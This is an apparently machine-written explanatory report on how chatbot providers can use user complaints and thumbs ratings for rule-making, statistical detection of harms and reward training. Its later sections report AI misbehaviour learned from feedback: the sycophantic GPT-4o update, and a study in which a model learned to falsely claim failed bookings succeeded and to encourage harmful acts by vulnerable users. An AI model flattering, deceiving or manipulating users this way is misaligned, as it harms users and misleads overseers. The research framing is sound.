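- GPT-4 wrote new versions of the questions by varying one of these factors. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it separately, and in a third they shared it with the company.
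- Members of the public would then rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of response was, and correct any versions that made no sense.

Upheld complaints could replace the Reddit questions. Staff could vary the details of a case by changing the dentist to a government minister, making the fraud allegation true, moving the fraud 30 years into the past, or making an anonymous post the only source. If people accept an answer that mentions a conviction from last year but object to one that mentions a conviction from 1996, the rule needs a time limit.

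Feng and colleagues intended the collection to supplement written rules. Because nobody has to train it into a model, a provider could keep using it after switching to a new model. One limit is that members of the public can judge whether an answer is appropriate but not whether a dentist has a licence. The researchers were also still looking for a way to tell when they had collected enough judgements.

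Some evidence suggests that cases work better than rules alone. *Case Law Grounding* (2024), by two of the same researchers, Chen and Zhang, compared the two approaches across five groups and communities. In four of them, decisions that drew on past cases matched the group's own judgements better than decisions that drew on written guidelines. The study did not cover complaints about chatbots, where decisions might be harder or past cases less consistent.

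A provider should let only some of its decisions on complaints become precedents. Reviewers would decide hundreds of cases a week, usually after hearing only one side, and would get some wrong. It would be safer to choose a few cases, publish them without the complainants' names, and invite comments before changing a rule. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, makes a similar distinction. Its full decisions may involve public comments, but its summary decisions, in which Meta has already admitted a mistake, don't involve comments or count as precedents.

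### What one breast cancer post changed

The Oversight Board's best-known decision about an automated mistake shows both the effect and the limits of a single complaint. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post, although the company's rules allowed nudity for this purpose. According to the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the automated systems had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese on the picture.

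Facebook, as the company was then called, restored the post in December after the Board took up the case. It argued there was nothing left to decide, because it and the user now agreed. The Board disagreed for several reasons. The post had missed the whole October awareness campaign, and restoring it could not undo that. The user was also entitled to a full explanation. And the company had committed to act on "identical content with parallel context", so a decision would help other people too.

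That commitment would be harder for a chatbot provider to keep. A social network can search for copies of a picture, but a chatbot may repeat the same accusation in different words and about different people. The provider would have to search for answers that were wrong for the same reason.

In January 2021 the Board told Facebook to keep the post up and recommended changes for everyone. These included:

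- better detection of text on pictures;
- clearer nudity rules on Instagram;
- a right to have a human review appeals against automated nudity decisions;
- regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals.

Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* describes the company's commitment to improve detection by using more training data and relying more on human reviewers when the automated system was unsure. In July 2021, Meta improved recognition of text about breast cancer on Instagram. Over 30 days in February and March 2023, the improvements helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. The Board later cited 1,000 for a slightly later period of about four weeks. Both figures count posts sent to reviewers, so neither shows how many stayed up.

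One complaint had therefore led to a general change that probably helped thousands of people who never complained. But the mistakes continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) describes 15 posts from October and November 2024 that Meta removed, then restored after the Board asked about them. Six were illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four told personal stories. Meta accepts in its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that it was wrong to remove them.

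Like reversal rates, these 15 cases can't show whether Meta's error rate rose or fell after 2021. The recommended audits could have shown this, but the Oversight Board considers that Meta never addressed that recommendation, because the company treated it as part of the work on text detection. Meta also declined to guarantee human review of appeals, saying that human reviewers already handled most of them unless too few reviewers were available.

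The case also shows the risk of relying on written rules. Facebook's detailed rules already allowed pictures like the Brazilian user's, although Instagram's shorter guidelines didn't mention breast cancer awareness. Better wording would not have saved the post, because the classifier didn't apply the exception. A chatbot provider could likewise have a good rule about unsupported accusations and a model that often breaks it, so it needs to evaluate whether the model follows the rule.

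### When complaints add up to a pattern

The Board could find out what went wrong from one post, but some problems can't be seen in a single case. If a chatbot gives one person bad medical advice in Portuguese, that may be an ordinary mistake. The provider needs many cases to learn whether the chatbot gives worse advice in Portuguese than in other languages. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems don't deliberately combine reports in this way and seem to have had little effect beyond the reports themselves.

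Suppose that people who write in Portuguese make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and that they sent 18 of the last 100 complaints about wrong medical advice. If language made no difference, the provider would expect about 10. The chance of getting 18 or more is

P(X ≥ 18) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.01,

where the sum runs from k = 18 to k = 100, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k complaints out of 100. Chance alone would therefore produce a result like this about once in 100 times.

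That is fairly strong evidence if Portuguese was the only language the provider had reason to check. If it checked 29 separate groups, the chance that at least one would look this unusual by luck would be about 1 − 0.99²⁹, or 25%. Checking again after every new complaint would create more chances for a false alarm.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, adapted statistical tests to deal with both problems. The tests compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the population, q. An alarm means that the group's share of reports is more than β times q, where the person running the test chooses β. With β = 2, for instance, a group with 10% of the population has to account for more than 20% of the reports.

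One of their tests works like a series of bets against the assumption that the group is not overrepresented. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 for each group. After each report, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(x − βq),

where x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, which the test adjusts as it goes. Reports from the group make the stake grow, and other reports shrink it. If the group isn't overrepresented, the stake is very unlikely ever to become large, no matter how often someone looks at it. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable risk of any false alarm. For 29 groups and a 10% risk, that is 290.

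The Portuguese example falls well short of this. Even with β = 1 and the best fixed bet in hindsight, 18 complaints out of 100 would leave a stake of only about 19. The provider should wait for more complaints or investigate in another way before concluding anything.

#### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they had arrived. With β = 2, the betting test raised an alarm about men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and about males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk.

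This is an impressive result, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that early case studies could have led someone to check for it at the time. A chatbot provider might first have to sort its complaints into dozens of possible problems, and each one it tested would add another chance of a false alarm.

Their other dataset covered 2019 mortgage applications at three of the largest US lenders. Journalists had already found racial disparities in loan approvals, so the researchers asked whether complaints from rejected applicants could have revealed those disparities. No such complaints existed, so they simulated them for about 183,000 rejected applicants in 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm they wanted to detect was rejection despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

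With β = 1.2, the betting test needed 403 to 638 complaints on average to raise its first alarm, depending on which applicants complained most. The groups it flagged first suffered the harm about 65% to 70% more often than the average applicant. With β = 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later. The test also takes longer to detect small groups than large ones that suffer equally, so a provider that waits for an alarm will tend to help large groups first.

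The results were worse when the applicants with the weakest finances complained most. Alarms came sooner, but the groups they identified had usually suffered less harm. In one setting, a faster and less cautious test flagged groups that suffered the harm only 5% more often than average. That figure is an outlier, but it shows that complaints can be a poor guide to harm.

#### When a group simply reports more often

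The same problem could explain all the extra complaints in Portuguese. Consider two imaginary chatbots, each with 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 write in Portuguese:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese users who got wrong advice | 100 | 200 |
| Share of them who complained | 20% | 10% |
| Complaints in Portuguese | 20 | 20 |
| Other users who got wrong advice | 900 | 900 |
| Share of them who complained | 10% | 10% |
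| Complaints in other languages | 90 | 90 |
| Portuguese share of complaints | 18% | 18% |

Two chatbots can receive identical complaints for different reasons. Chatbot A gives equally good advice in every language, but its Portuguese-speaking users complain twice as readily, perhaps because a consumer group in Brazil has told people how to complain. Chatbot B gives wrong advice twice as often in Portuguese. However many complaints arrive, no statistical test on the complaints alone can tell the two chatbots apart.

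Dai and colleagues show how much a provider has to assume. Let b be the number of complaints per wrong answer in the group, divided by the same figure for all users. If the group's share of complaints is at least β times its share of users, then

the group's risk ÷ the average risk ≥ β ÷ b.

For chatbot A, both β and b are about 1.8, so the group's risk may be no higher than average. For chatbot B, b is 1, so the risk is at least 1.8 times the average. If the provider is confident that b is no more than 1.25, the same overrepresentation would imply a risk at least 1.44 times the average. But with only 100 complaints, the group's true share of complaints could plausibly be from 12% to 27%, and at 12% the extra complaints could still be due to reporting.

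The test also misses errors that affect every group equally. If a chatbot gave wrong advice to one user in ten in every language, no language would be overrepresented, so the test would raise no alarm. To use the test, the provider must also know the size of each group in the relevant population. That is possible for languages, but much harder for complaints like the dentist's, where the relevant population is everyone users ask about.

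A provider that notices the 18 complaints should test the model before deciding whether to retrain it. It can write 1,000 medical questions, put them to the chatbot in Portuguese and in English, and have doctors who speak both languages mark the answers. Suppose they find 40 wrong answers in Portuguese and 20 in English. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 100 times, and it doesn't depend on who complains. The provider would then have good reason to change the weights, and a set of questions for testing the new version.

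## Turning flags into training data: what they measure and where they mislead

Once the provider decides to change the model's weights, it needs training examples, and user flags are its cheapest source. Whether they are a good source depends on how the provider uses them in training and why users flagged the outputs.

### From flag to training example

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose someone asks how to store a knocked-out tooth, and a rater prefers "in milk" to "in a dry tissue". The reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the scores into a probability:

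P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the conversation so far, A and B are the two answers, r is the score, and σ is a function that squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. If milk scores 1.5 and the tissue scores 0.5, the formula predicts that raters will prefer milk about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

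which is 0.31 in this case and would be 1.31 if the scores were the other way round. Meta trained the main reward model for its Instagram characters like this, as Nie and colleagues describe.

Raters can also produce many pairs at once by ranking several answers. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) reports that raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons.

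The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a single score means little. Meta's team learned this when it picked prompts with low average scores in order to find difficult ones. Longer conversations got lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the selection contained four times too many romantic and role-play prompts.

Users rarely supply pairs, but the provider can still train a reward model to predict whether an answer will get a flag, by lowering the loss

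−[s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)],

where s is 1 if the user flagged the answer and 0 if not, and p is the probability of a flag that the model predicted.

Training a reward model without pairs reduces its accuracy surprisingly little. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired preferences, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and treated the rest as single ratings. The resulting reward model was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But the labels still came from people who had compared two answers, so the test doesn't show that ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are nearly as good.

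Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the reward model and applies single ratings directly to the chatbot. It starts from how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

c = log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)),

where y is the answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives it after the conversation x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gave it. Training then tries to raise

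σ(β(c − z)) for an answer with a thumbs-up, and

σ(β(z − c)) for an answer with a thumbs-down.

The reference point z is the average change across the model's answers, and β sets how sharply the result responds to differences from it. Training makes liked answers more likely relative to this reference point and disliked ones less likely. The provider can give thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs different weights, which helps when one is much rarer than the other. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

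A flag can also be used just to select an answer for review. A reviewer decides whether the flagged answer is wrong and, if so, picks or writes a better one, which produces a pair for the Bradley-Terry formula. OpenAI did something similar with non-factual answers when it trained GPT-4. This method costs the most per example, but it is the only one of these where someone checks whether the user was right.

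### What a thumbs-down measures

Consider a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong. Users flag 20% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. That makes 200 flags on wrong answers and 270 on right ones, so the chance that a flagged answer is wrong is

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.03) ≈ 43%.

Users in this example are nearly seven times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, but most of their flags are on right answers because right answers are much more common. If the provider labelled every flagged answer "wrong", more than half of those labels would be mistaken.

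The problem gets worse as the chatbot gets better. Here is the same chatbot after two rounds of improvement, with users behaving as before:

| Wrong answers | Flags on wrong answers | Flags on right answers | Flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 270 | 43% |
| 5% | 100 | 285 | 26% |
| 2% | 40 | 294 | 12% |

Errors fall by four-fifths from the first row to the last, but flags fall by less than a third. A manager who watched only the flags would badly underestimate the improvement.

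Mistaken labels do limited damage if they are random. If a share e of users press the wrong thumb by accident, regardless of how good the answer is, the difference in thumbs-down rates between a bad answer and a good one shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true size. With e = 10%, the difference is still 80% as large and the bad answer still gets the higher rate, so the provider can make up for the noise with more data.

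Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the error when people dislike an answer because it is correct. Suppose a patient asks whether he can get his money back for a failed root canal, and the law gives him no refund. The correct answer gets a thumbs-down from 12% of the people who receive it, while a wrong answer promising a refund gets a thumbs-down from 4%. A reward model trained on these ratings would score the wrong answer higher, and ten times as many ratings would only make it do this more consistently.

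At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on heart emojis. It gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused to help them. The team tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this made only a marginal difference. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

Praise can mislead in the same way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines what people wrote back to chatbots in two public collections of conversations. Users' messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read these messages and found that people tended to praise the chatbot for going along with improper requests. Refusals made up fewer than 3% of answers, though, and were about as common before criticism as before praise, so anger at refusals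 can't explain much of the criticism in those collections.

### Ratings that don't say what they are about

A thumbs-down doesn't show which part of an answer the user disliked, or whether the answer was the problem at all. Nie and colleagues found four ways in which this confused the reward models that Meta trained on user reactions:

- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question and gave it to the final answer. The models therefore favoured long answers over questions.
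- Thumbs-ups tended to come at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the models rewarded flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play or making images, attracted a different mix of thumbs from others. A model could predict the rating from the activity without judging the answer.
- Users who were already happy or annoyed showed it in earlier messages, and the models relied on that mood too much.

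Other ratings are clear but apply to only one person. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan has a fair point, but training on it would give the next person a vegan recipe they didn't ask for. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model sort real feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of the feedback that way. A human who checked 165 of these classifications agreed with 86% of them. A thumbs-down without a comment couldn't have been sorted this way.

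### People who stay silent

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy users, u the chance that a satisfied user presses thumbs-up, and d the chance that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs-down. The share of ratings that are positive is then

qu ÷ (qu + (1 − q)d),

which equals q only if u and d are the same. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of answers were satisfactory, against a corrected estimate of 83%. By the formula above, that gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine times as likely to respond. The figures come from an earlier publication of the same correction method, so they are not independent evidence that it works.

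The method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. This deals with a common distortion, where users rate some topics more often than others. If coding questions made up a tenth of conversations but half of all ratings, a plain average would give coding half the weight.

Reweighting by topic can't correct for differences in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond within a topic. Suppose 1,000 answers about dental care got 20 thumbs-ups and 30 thumbs-downs. Perhaps 800 users were satisfied and 2.5% of them responded, while 200 were dissatisfied and 15% of them responded. The ratings would be the same if only 400 users were satisfied and 5% of each group responded.

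Morandi and Viswanathan ran into this problem when they simulated users' ratings on a public dataset, with GPT-4's scores standing in for the truth. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method was off by 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. The versions they tried without such assumptions were off by 22 to 33 points. They think a provider can estimate these response rates from its own feedback counts, but the dental example suggests otherwise, because the counts are the same in both cases. It would be safer to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, and offer them something for replying.

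Groups of people also differ in how readily they report problems, which could have explained the extra complaints in Portuguese. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024) measured this difference for city services using duplicate reports. Once somebody has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, so the time until the next report of the same tree shows how readily people there report. If second reports take two days in one neighbourhood and six in another, the first neighbourhood reports three times as fast. In more than 100,000 reports from New York and 900,000 from Chicago, reporting speed differed substantially between neighbourhoods and along socioeconomic lines.

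A chatbot provider can rarely copy this, because each answer usually goes to one person in a private chat. It might work for popular questions, where many people get nearly identical answers.

### The update that flattered users

The best-known case of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings misleading training is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud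 of them for speaking their truth.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably made the shift larger. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much the ratings had contributed compared with the other changes. The ratings were therefore probably part of the cause, but the case does not show that they would have caused the shift alone.

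OpenAI did not catch the sycophancy before release. Its release process had no test for it, and its other tests of the model's behaviour mostly looked good. A trial with a small number of users also looked good, but the company judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, which favoured a model trained to earn a thumbs-up. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

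OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. By the end of July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

### Learning to please

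Meta's experiments with heart emojis show the same kind of trade-off in a controlled setting. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 1.28 | 2.8% |

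People often send a heart when they say goodbye, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The models learned this pattern in training. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one that weighted hearts more heavily sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to users who were still chatting. Users did give extra hearts, but some were probably for ending conversations.

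Training on user feedback can also teach a model to deceive users and to single out those who reward harmful advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with repeated rounds of KTO on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a tool for booking trips failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Users whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot gave better ratings when it encouraged them. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

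The model treated the other 98% of users well, so an average score would hardly have changed. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. However, the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and the model was small and is now old. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are.

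Ratings from real users suggest that some harms go unflagged. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a classifier to search more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had written and regretting it, but above average when they had come to believe something false. People can't object to a harm they haven't noticed, so someone in Allan Brooks's position might have given ChatGPT a thumbs-up for weeks.

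The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing answers by its scores didn't much change how often the worrying behaviour occurred. That is better than the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it means this kind of training doesn't remove the problem by itself.

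### Whether written feedback is better

Written feedback can explain what was wrong with an answer, but the evidence that training on it helps is mixed. Liu and colleagues searched collections of conversations for ones in which a user had criticised an answer, and had a stronger model rewrite the answer using the criticism. They then trained two small models on 20,000 rewritten answers from each collection. The score of one model, Vicuna-7B, rose from 6.1 to between 6.7 and 6.9 on a test of 80 short questions. On longer and harder questions, its score fell from 26.0 to about 24, whereas training on the stronger model's answers to randomly chosen prompts raised it to nearly 29. The researchers suggest that a model that learns to guess unspoken wishes may become worse at following detailed instructions.

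They also used KTO to train two models on the feedback, treating praise as a thumbs-up and criticism as a thumbs-down. Vicuna-7B barely changed on the short questions and got worse on the hard ones. Mistral-7B improved, but how much depended heavily on which collection the feedback came from.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback was better than it looked, and that the fault lay with the language models researchers use as judges. They asked two models to improve answers that real users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. Seeing it raised the share of problems the larger model fixed from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's share from 26% to 53%. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which revision was better. The judge chose the one with the fix in only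 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

Another AI model decided whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's. That is a good reason to distrust AI judges here, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. In a cleaner test, where the researchers planted the errors themselves, the agreement was strong and feedback still helped, though the larger model gained less. The experiment was also about repairing single answers, and a model that can use a criticism to fix one answer may still learn the wrong general lesson from thousands of criticisms.

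*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes a more direct approach, based on the observation that a chatbot often gives a better answer after the user's next message. The method trains the model to make its first answer more like the one it would have given after seeing that message, without a reward model or any ratings. On real conversations, this improved the model's scores for alignment and following instructions without making it worse at other things. The method could still share some of the problems of thumbs ratings. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong and the chatbot gives in, training would move the model towards the worse answer.

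### Cleaning the signal

A provider has several ways to make flags more reliable, and each of them gives something up.

| Method | What it improves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on complaints that a reviewer has upheld | The accuracy of the labels | Most of the data |
| Weight examples by how far reviewers agree | The influence of doubtful labels | Minority views and hard cases |
| Limit the weight of thumbs in training | The balance with other goals | Some of what users rightly dislike |
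| Use flags to find test questions, not as rewards | Protection against learning to please | Any direct effect on the model |

Reviewing flags makes the resulting labels much more accurate. Of the 470 flags in the example above, 200 were on wrong answers. A reviewer who judged 95% of answers correctly would uphold 190 of those and about 14 of the other 270, raising the share of correct labels from 43% to 93%.

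Reviewed complaints yield few training examples. If the provider with 500 complaints a week upheld 300 of them, it would get 300 examples. That may be enough to correct one specific fault, but not to teach a model how to write. Training only on upheld complaints would also skew the model, because the person who objected was right in every example. The provider should include rejected complaints too. When a former minister objects to a true statement about his conviction, the reviewer can pair that statement with an evasive answer and mark the true one as better. Reviewed complaints could then teach the model to keep stating unwelcome facts, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot do.

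Using several reviewers guards against individual mistakes. If each of three is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. The provider can then give an example full weight when all three agree and less when they split. Nie and colleagues tested whether this helps a reward model learn which answers people find engaging. They had three annotators judge each pair of answers, then trained one model only on unanimous pairs and another on one randomly chosen judgement per pair. On test pairs where all the annotators agreed, both models picked the preferred answer about 71% of the time, against 67% before training. Training only on unanimous pairs therefore made little difference, although it required three judgements per pair instead of one.

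On test pairs labelled by a single annotator, the trained models looked hardly better than the untrained one, because the labels were too noisy to show the improvement. A provider with a limited budget should probably assign its extra reviewers to the test questions. The researchers warn that judgments of fact may need stricter agreement among annotators than judgments of taste.

Another weakness of agreement is that it depends on who the reviewers are. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) studies an organisation that asks members of a community to judge a chatbot's answers and decides who judges which ones. The model learns from the average judgement of the people who saw each answer. The organisation could steer the result through its assignments alone, even if everyone judged honestly and each group took part in equal numbers. A provider could also skew the result by accident, for instance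 by sending all its questions about religion to an office in one country. Assigning reviewers at random would prevent this, but some questions need an expert.

Limiting the weight of thumbs is the simplest method, but a low weight is not always safe. Suppose training adds up two rewards:

total = main reward + w × thumbs reward,

where w is the weight on thumbs. Someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The main reward scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. The flattering answer wins if w is above 0.2. If the main reward barely distinguishes the two, with a gap of 0.02, then a weight of 0.03 is enough. A limit works only where some other reward measures what the thumbs miss, so a provider should check that before adding thumbs at all.

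In one version of Meta's characters, a reward model based on users' conversations scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7% of the time, while one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Users then chatted less with that version. Based on such results, Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far. They also no longer consider thumbs ratings suitable as a direct reward.

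Filtering the training data with AI judges seems less dependable. Williams and colleagues used judges to remove problematic conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that the judges didn't catch. Some users may also try to game the system, and a filter built for honest mistakes may not stop them.

Using flags only to find test questions avoids most of these problems. A mistaken flag then wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of rewarding a bad answer. Reviewers also have less to read. To find 100 wrong answers in the example, they would have to read about 1,000 answers picked at random but only 235 flagged ones. But a test doesn't improve the model. Someone still has to write the training examples, and these should differ from the test questions, or the test will show only that the model has memorised the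 answers.

Using flags to choose which answers reviewers read, then training on the reviewers' corrections, seems the right default for facts about people, medical advice and anything else where users can be pleased with a wrong answer. Thumbs can have a small direct weight in matters of style, where what counts is mostly whether users like the answer. Reviewers should also read some answers that nobody flagged. In the example, 800 of the 1,000 wrong answers never got a thumbs-down, and a random sample of 500 unflagged answers would contain about 42 of them.

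## Users who flag strategically

Strategic flagging means flagging an answer to change what the system does, whatever the flagger thinks of the answer. The users in the last example who flagged right answers did so honestly, because they disliked or misread them.

Once people know that flags change the model, some of them have a reason to do this. Suppose the manager of a chain of dental clinics earns more from implants than from bridges. He reads a balanced answer about replacing a missing tooth, finds nothing wrong with it, and presses thumbs-down in the hope that later versions will favour implants. This is worth his while if

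Δ × v > c,

where Δ is the chance that his flag changes the model's answers, v is what the change would be worth to him, and c is the cost of flagging. The quality of the answer doesn't come into it.

For most users Δ is so small that a dishonest flag isn't worth even one tap. The incentive is stronger for people who would gain a lot from a change, and for groups that flag together on a topic few other people rate. Say that 40 users have rated the chatbot's answers about an unusual gum treatment, and 30 of them pressed thumbs-up, an approval rate of 75%. If 30 people then agree to press thumbs-down, approval falls to

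30 ÷ (40 + 30) ≈ 43%.

If 3,000 of 4,000 users had rated an output positively, 30 people adding coordinated negative votes would lower its approval rate only from 75% to 74.4% (3,000 ÷ 4,030). Lowering it to 43% would take 3,000 such votes.

A topic with only 40 ratings may still come up often. If one answer in 1,000 gets a rating, about the rate at which Meta's users sent hearts, 40 ratings represent some 40,000 answers. Researchers have shown in published experiments that deliberately false ratings can change how a trained model behaves for all its users.

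### Four kinds of strategic flagging

#### Exaggeration

A sincere complainant may exaggerate. The dentist might write that she has lost forty patients when she knows of two, because she expects a plain report to go unread. Crawford and Gillespie (2014) observe in *What is a flag for?*, an essay on social media reporting tools, that users fit complicated feelings into menu categories to be heard. Even if the dentist exaggerates her losses, she is right that the chatbot's accusation is false, so a reviewer should judge the accusation separately from the number of patients.

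#### Organised campaigns

Many people can agree to flag the same outputs, as the 30 voters did, and some of them may never have read the answers. This kind of strategic flagging distorts ratings most easily. It is also the hardest to judge, because people with a genuine grievance organise too.

#### Commercial and political interest

Some flaggers want money or power. In *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment*, Bradbury (2026) describes people who file false copyright complaints against Instagram accounts and then charge the owners to withdraw the complaints. According to The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026), the demands start at $50, the amount one user with more than 1.5 million followers had to pay.

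The scam works because the account's owner suffers before anyone has decided whether the complaint is true. A chatbot provider is open to similar abuse if it withholds a disputed sentence while it investigates, as it should for the dentist. A dentist who did commit fraud could hide it from patients for months by complaining again after each rejection. The provider should put an end date on any temporary block and refuse to renew it without new evidence.

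#### Complaints written in bulk with AI

If each decision takes 45 minutes, someone who used a chatbot to write 1,000 different complaints in an afternoon would create 750 hours of work for the provider's staff. But the recent reports from complaints bodies are mostly about ordinary people who used AI to write a single complaint.

Those complaints can be hard to handle. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has received replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. *Using AI to write complaint letters?* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes travellers' letters that cite nonexistent laws and nearly always end with inflated demands and accusations of fraud. One cruise passenger regretted buying a $25,000 ring on board. When she asked Claude about it, it told her she was the victim of fraud. She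 seems to have believed this, so her accusation was exaggerated but not strategic.

Complaints can also increase without an increase in dishonest ones. Capital Brief reports that Australia's financial complaints authority received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, and has noticed growing use of AI. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, rose 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. The office attributes this partly to AI tools that suggest it to people looking for help. Those people may already have had good complaints but not known where to send them.

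Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026), a guide for public agencies, lists signs of AI-written text, such as very formal language, a rigid structure and repeated phrases. A lawyer's letter has the same features. The guide also notes that AI helps vulnerable people put a complaint into words. A British ombudsman quoted in The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman* has decided not to require people to declare AI use, even though she finds relevant evidence harder to pick out now.

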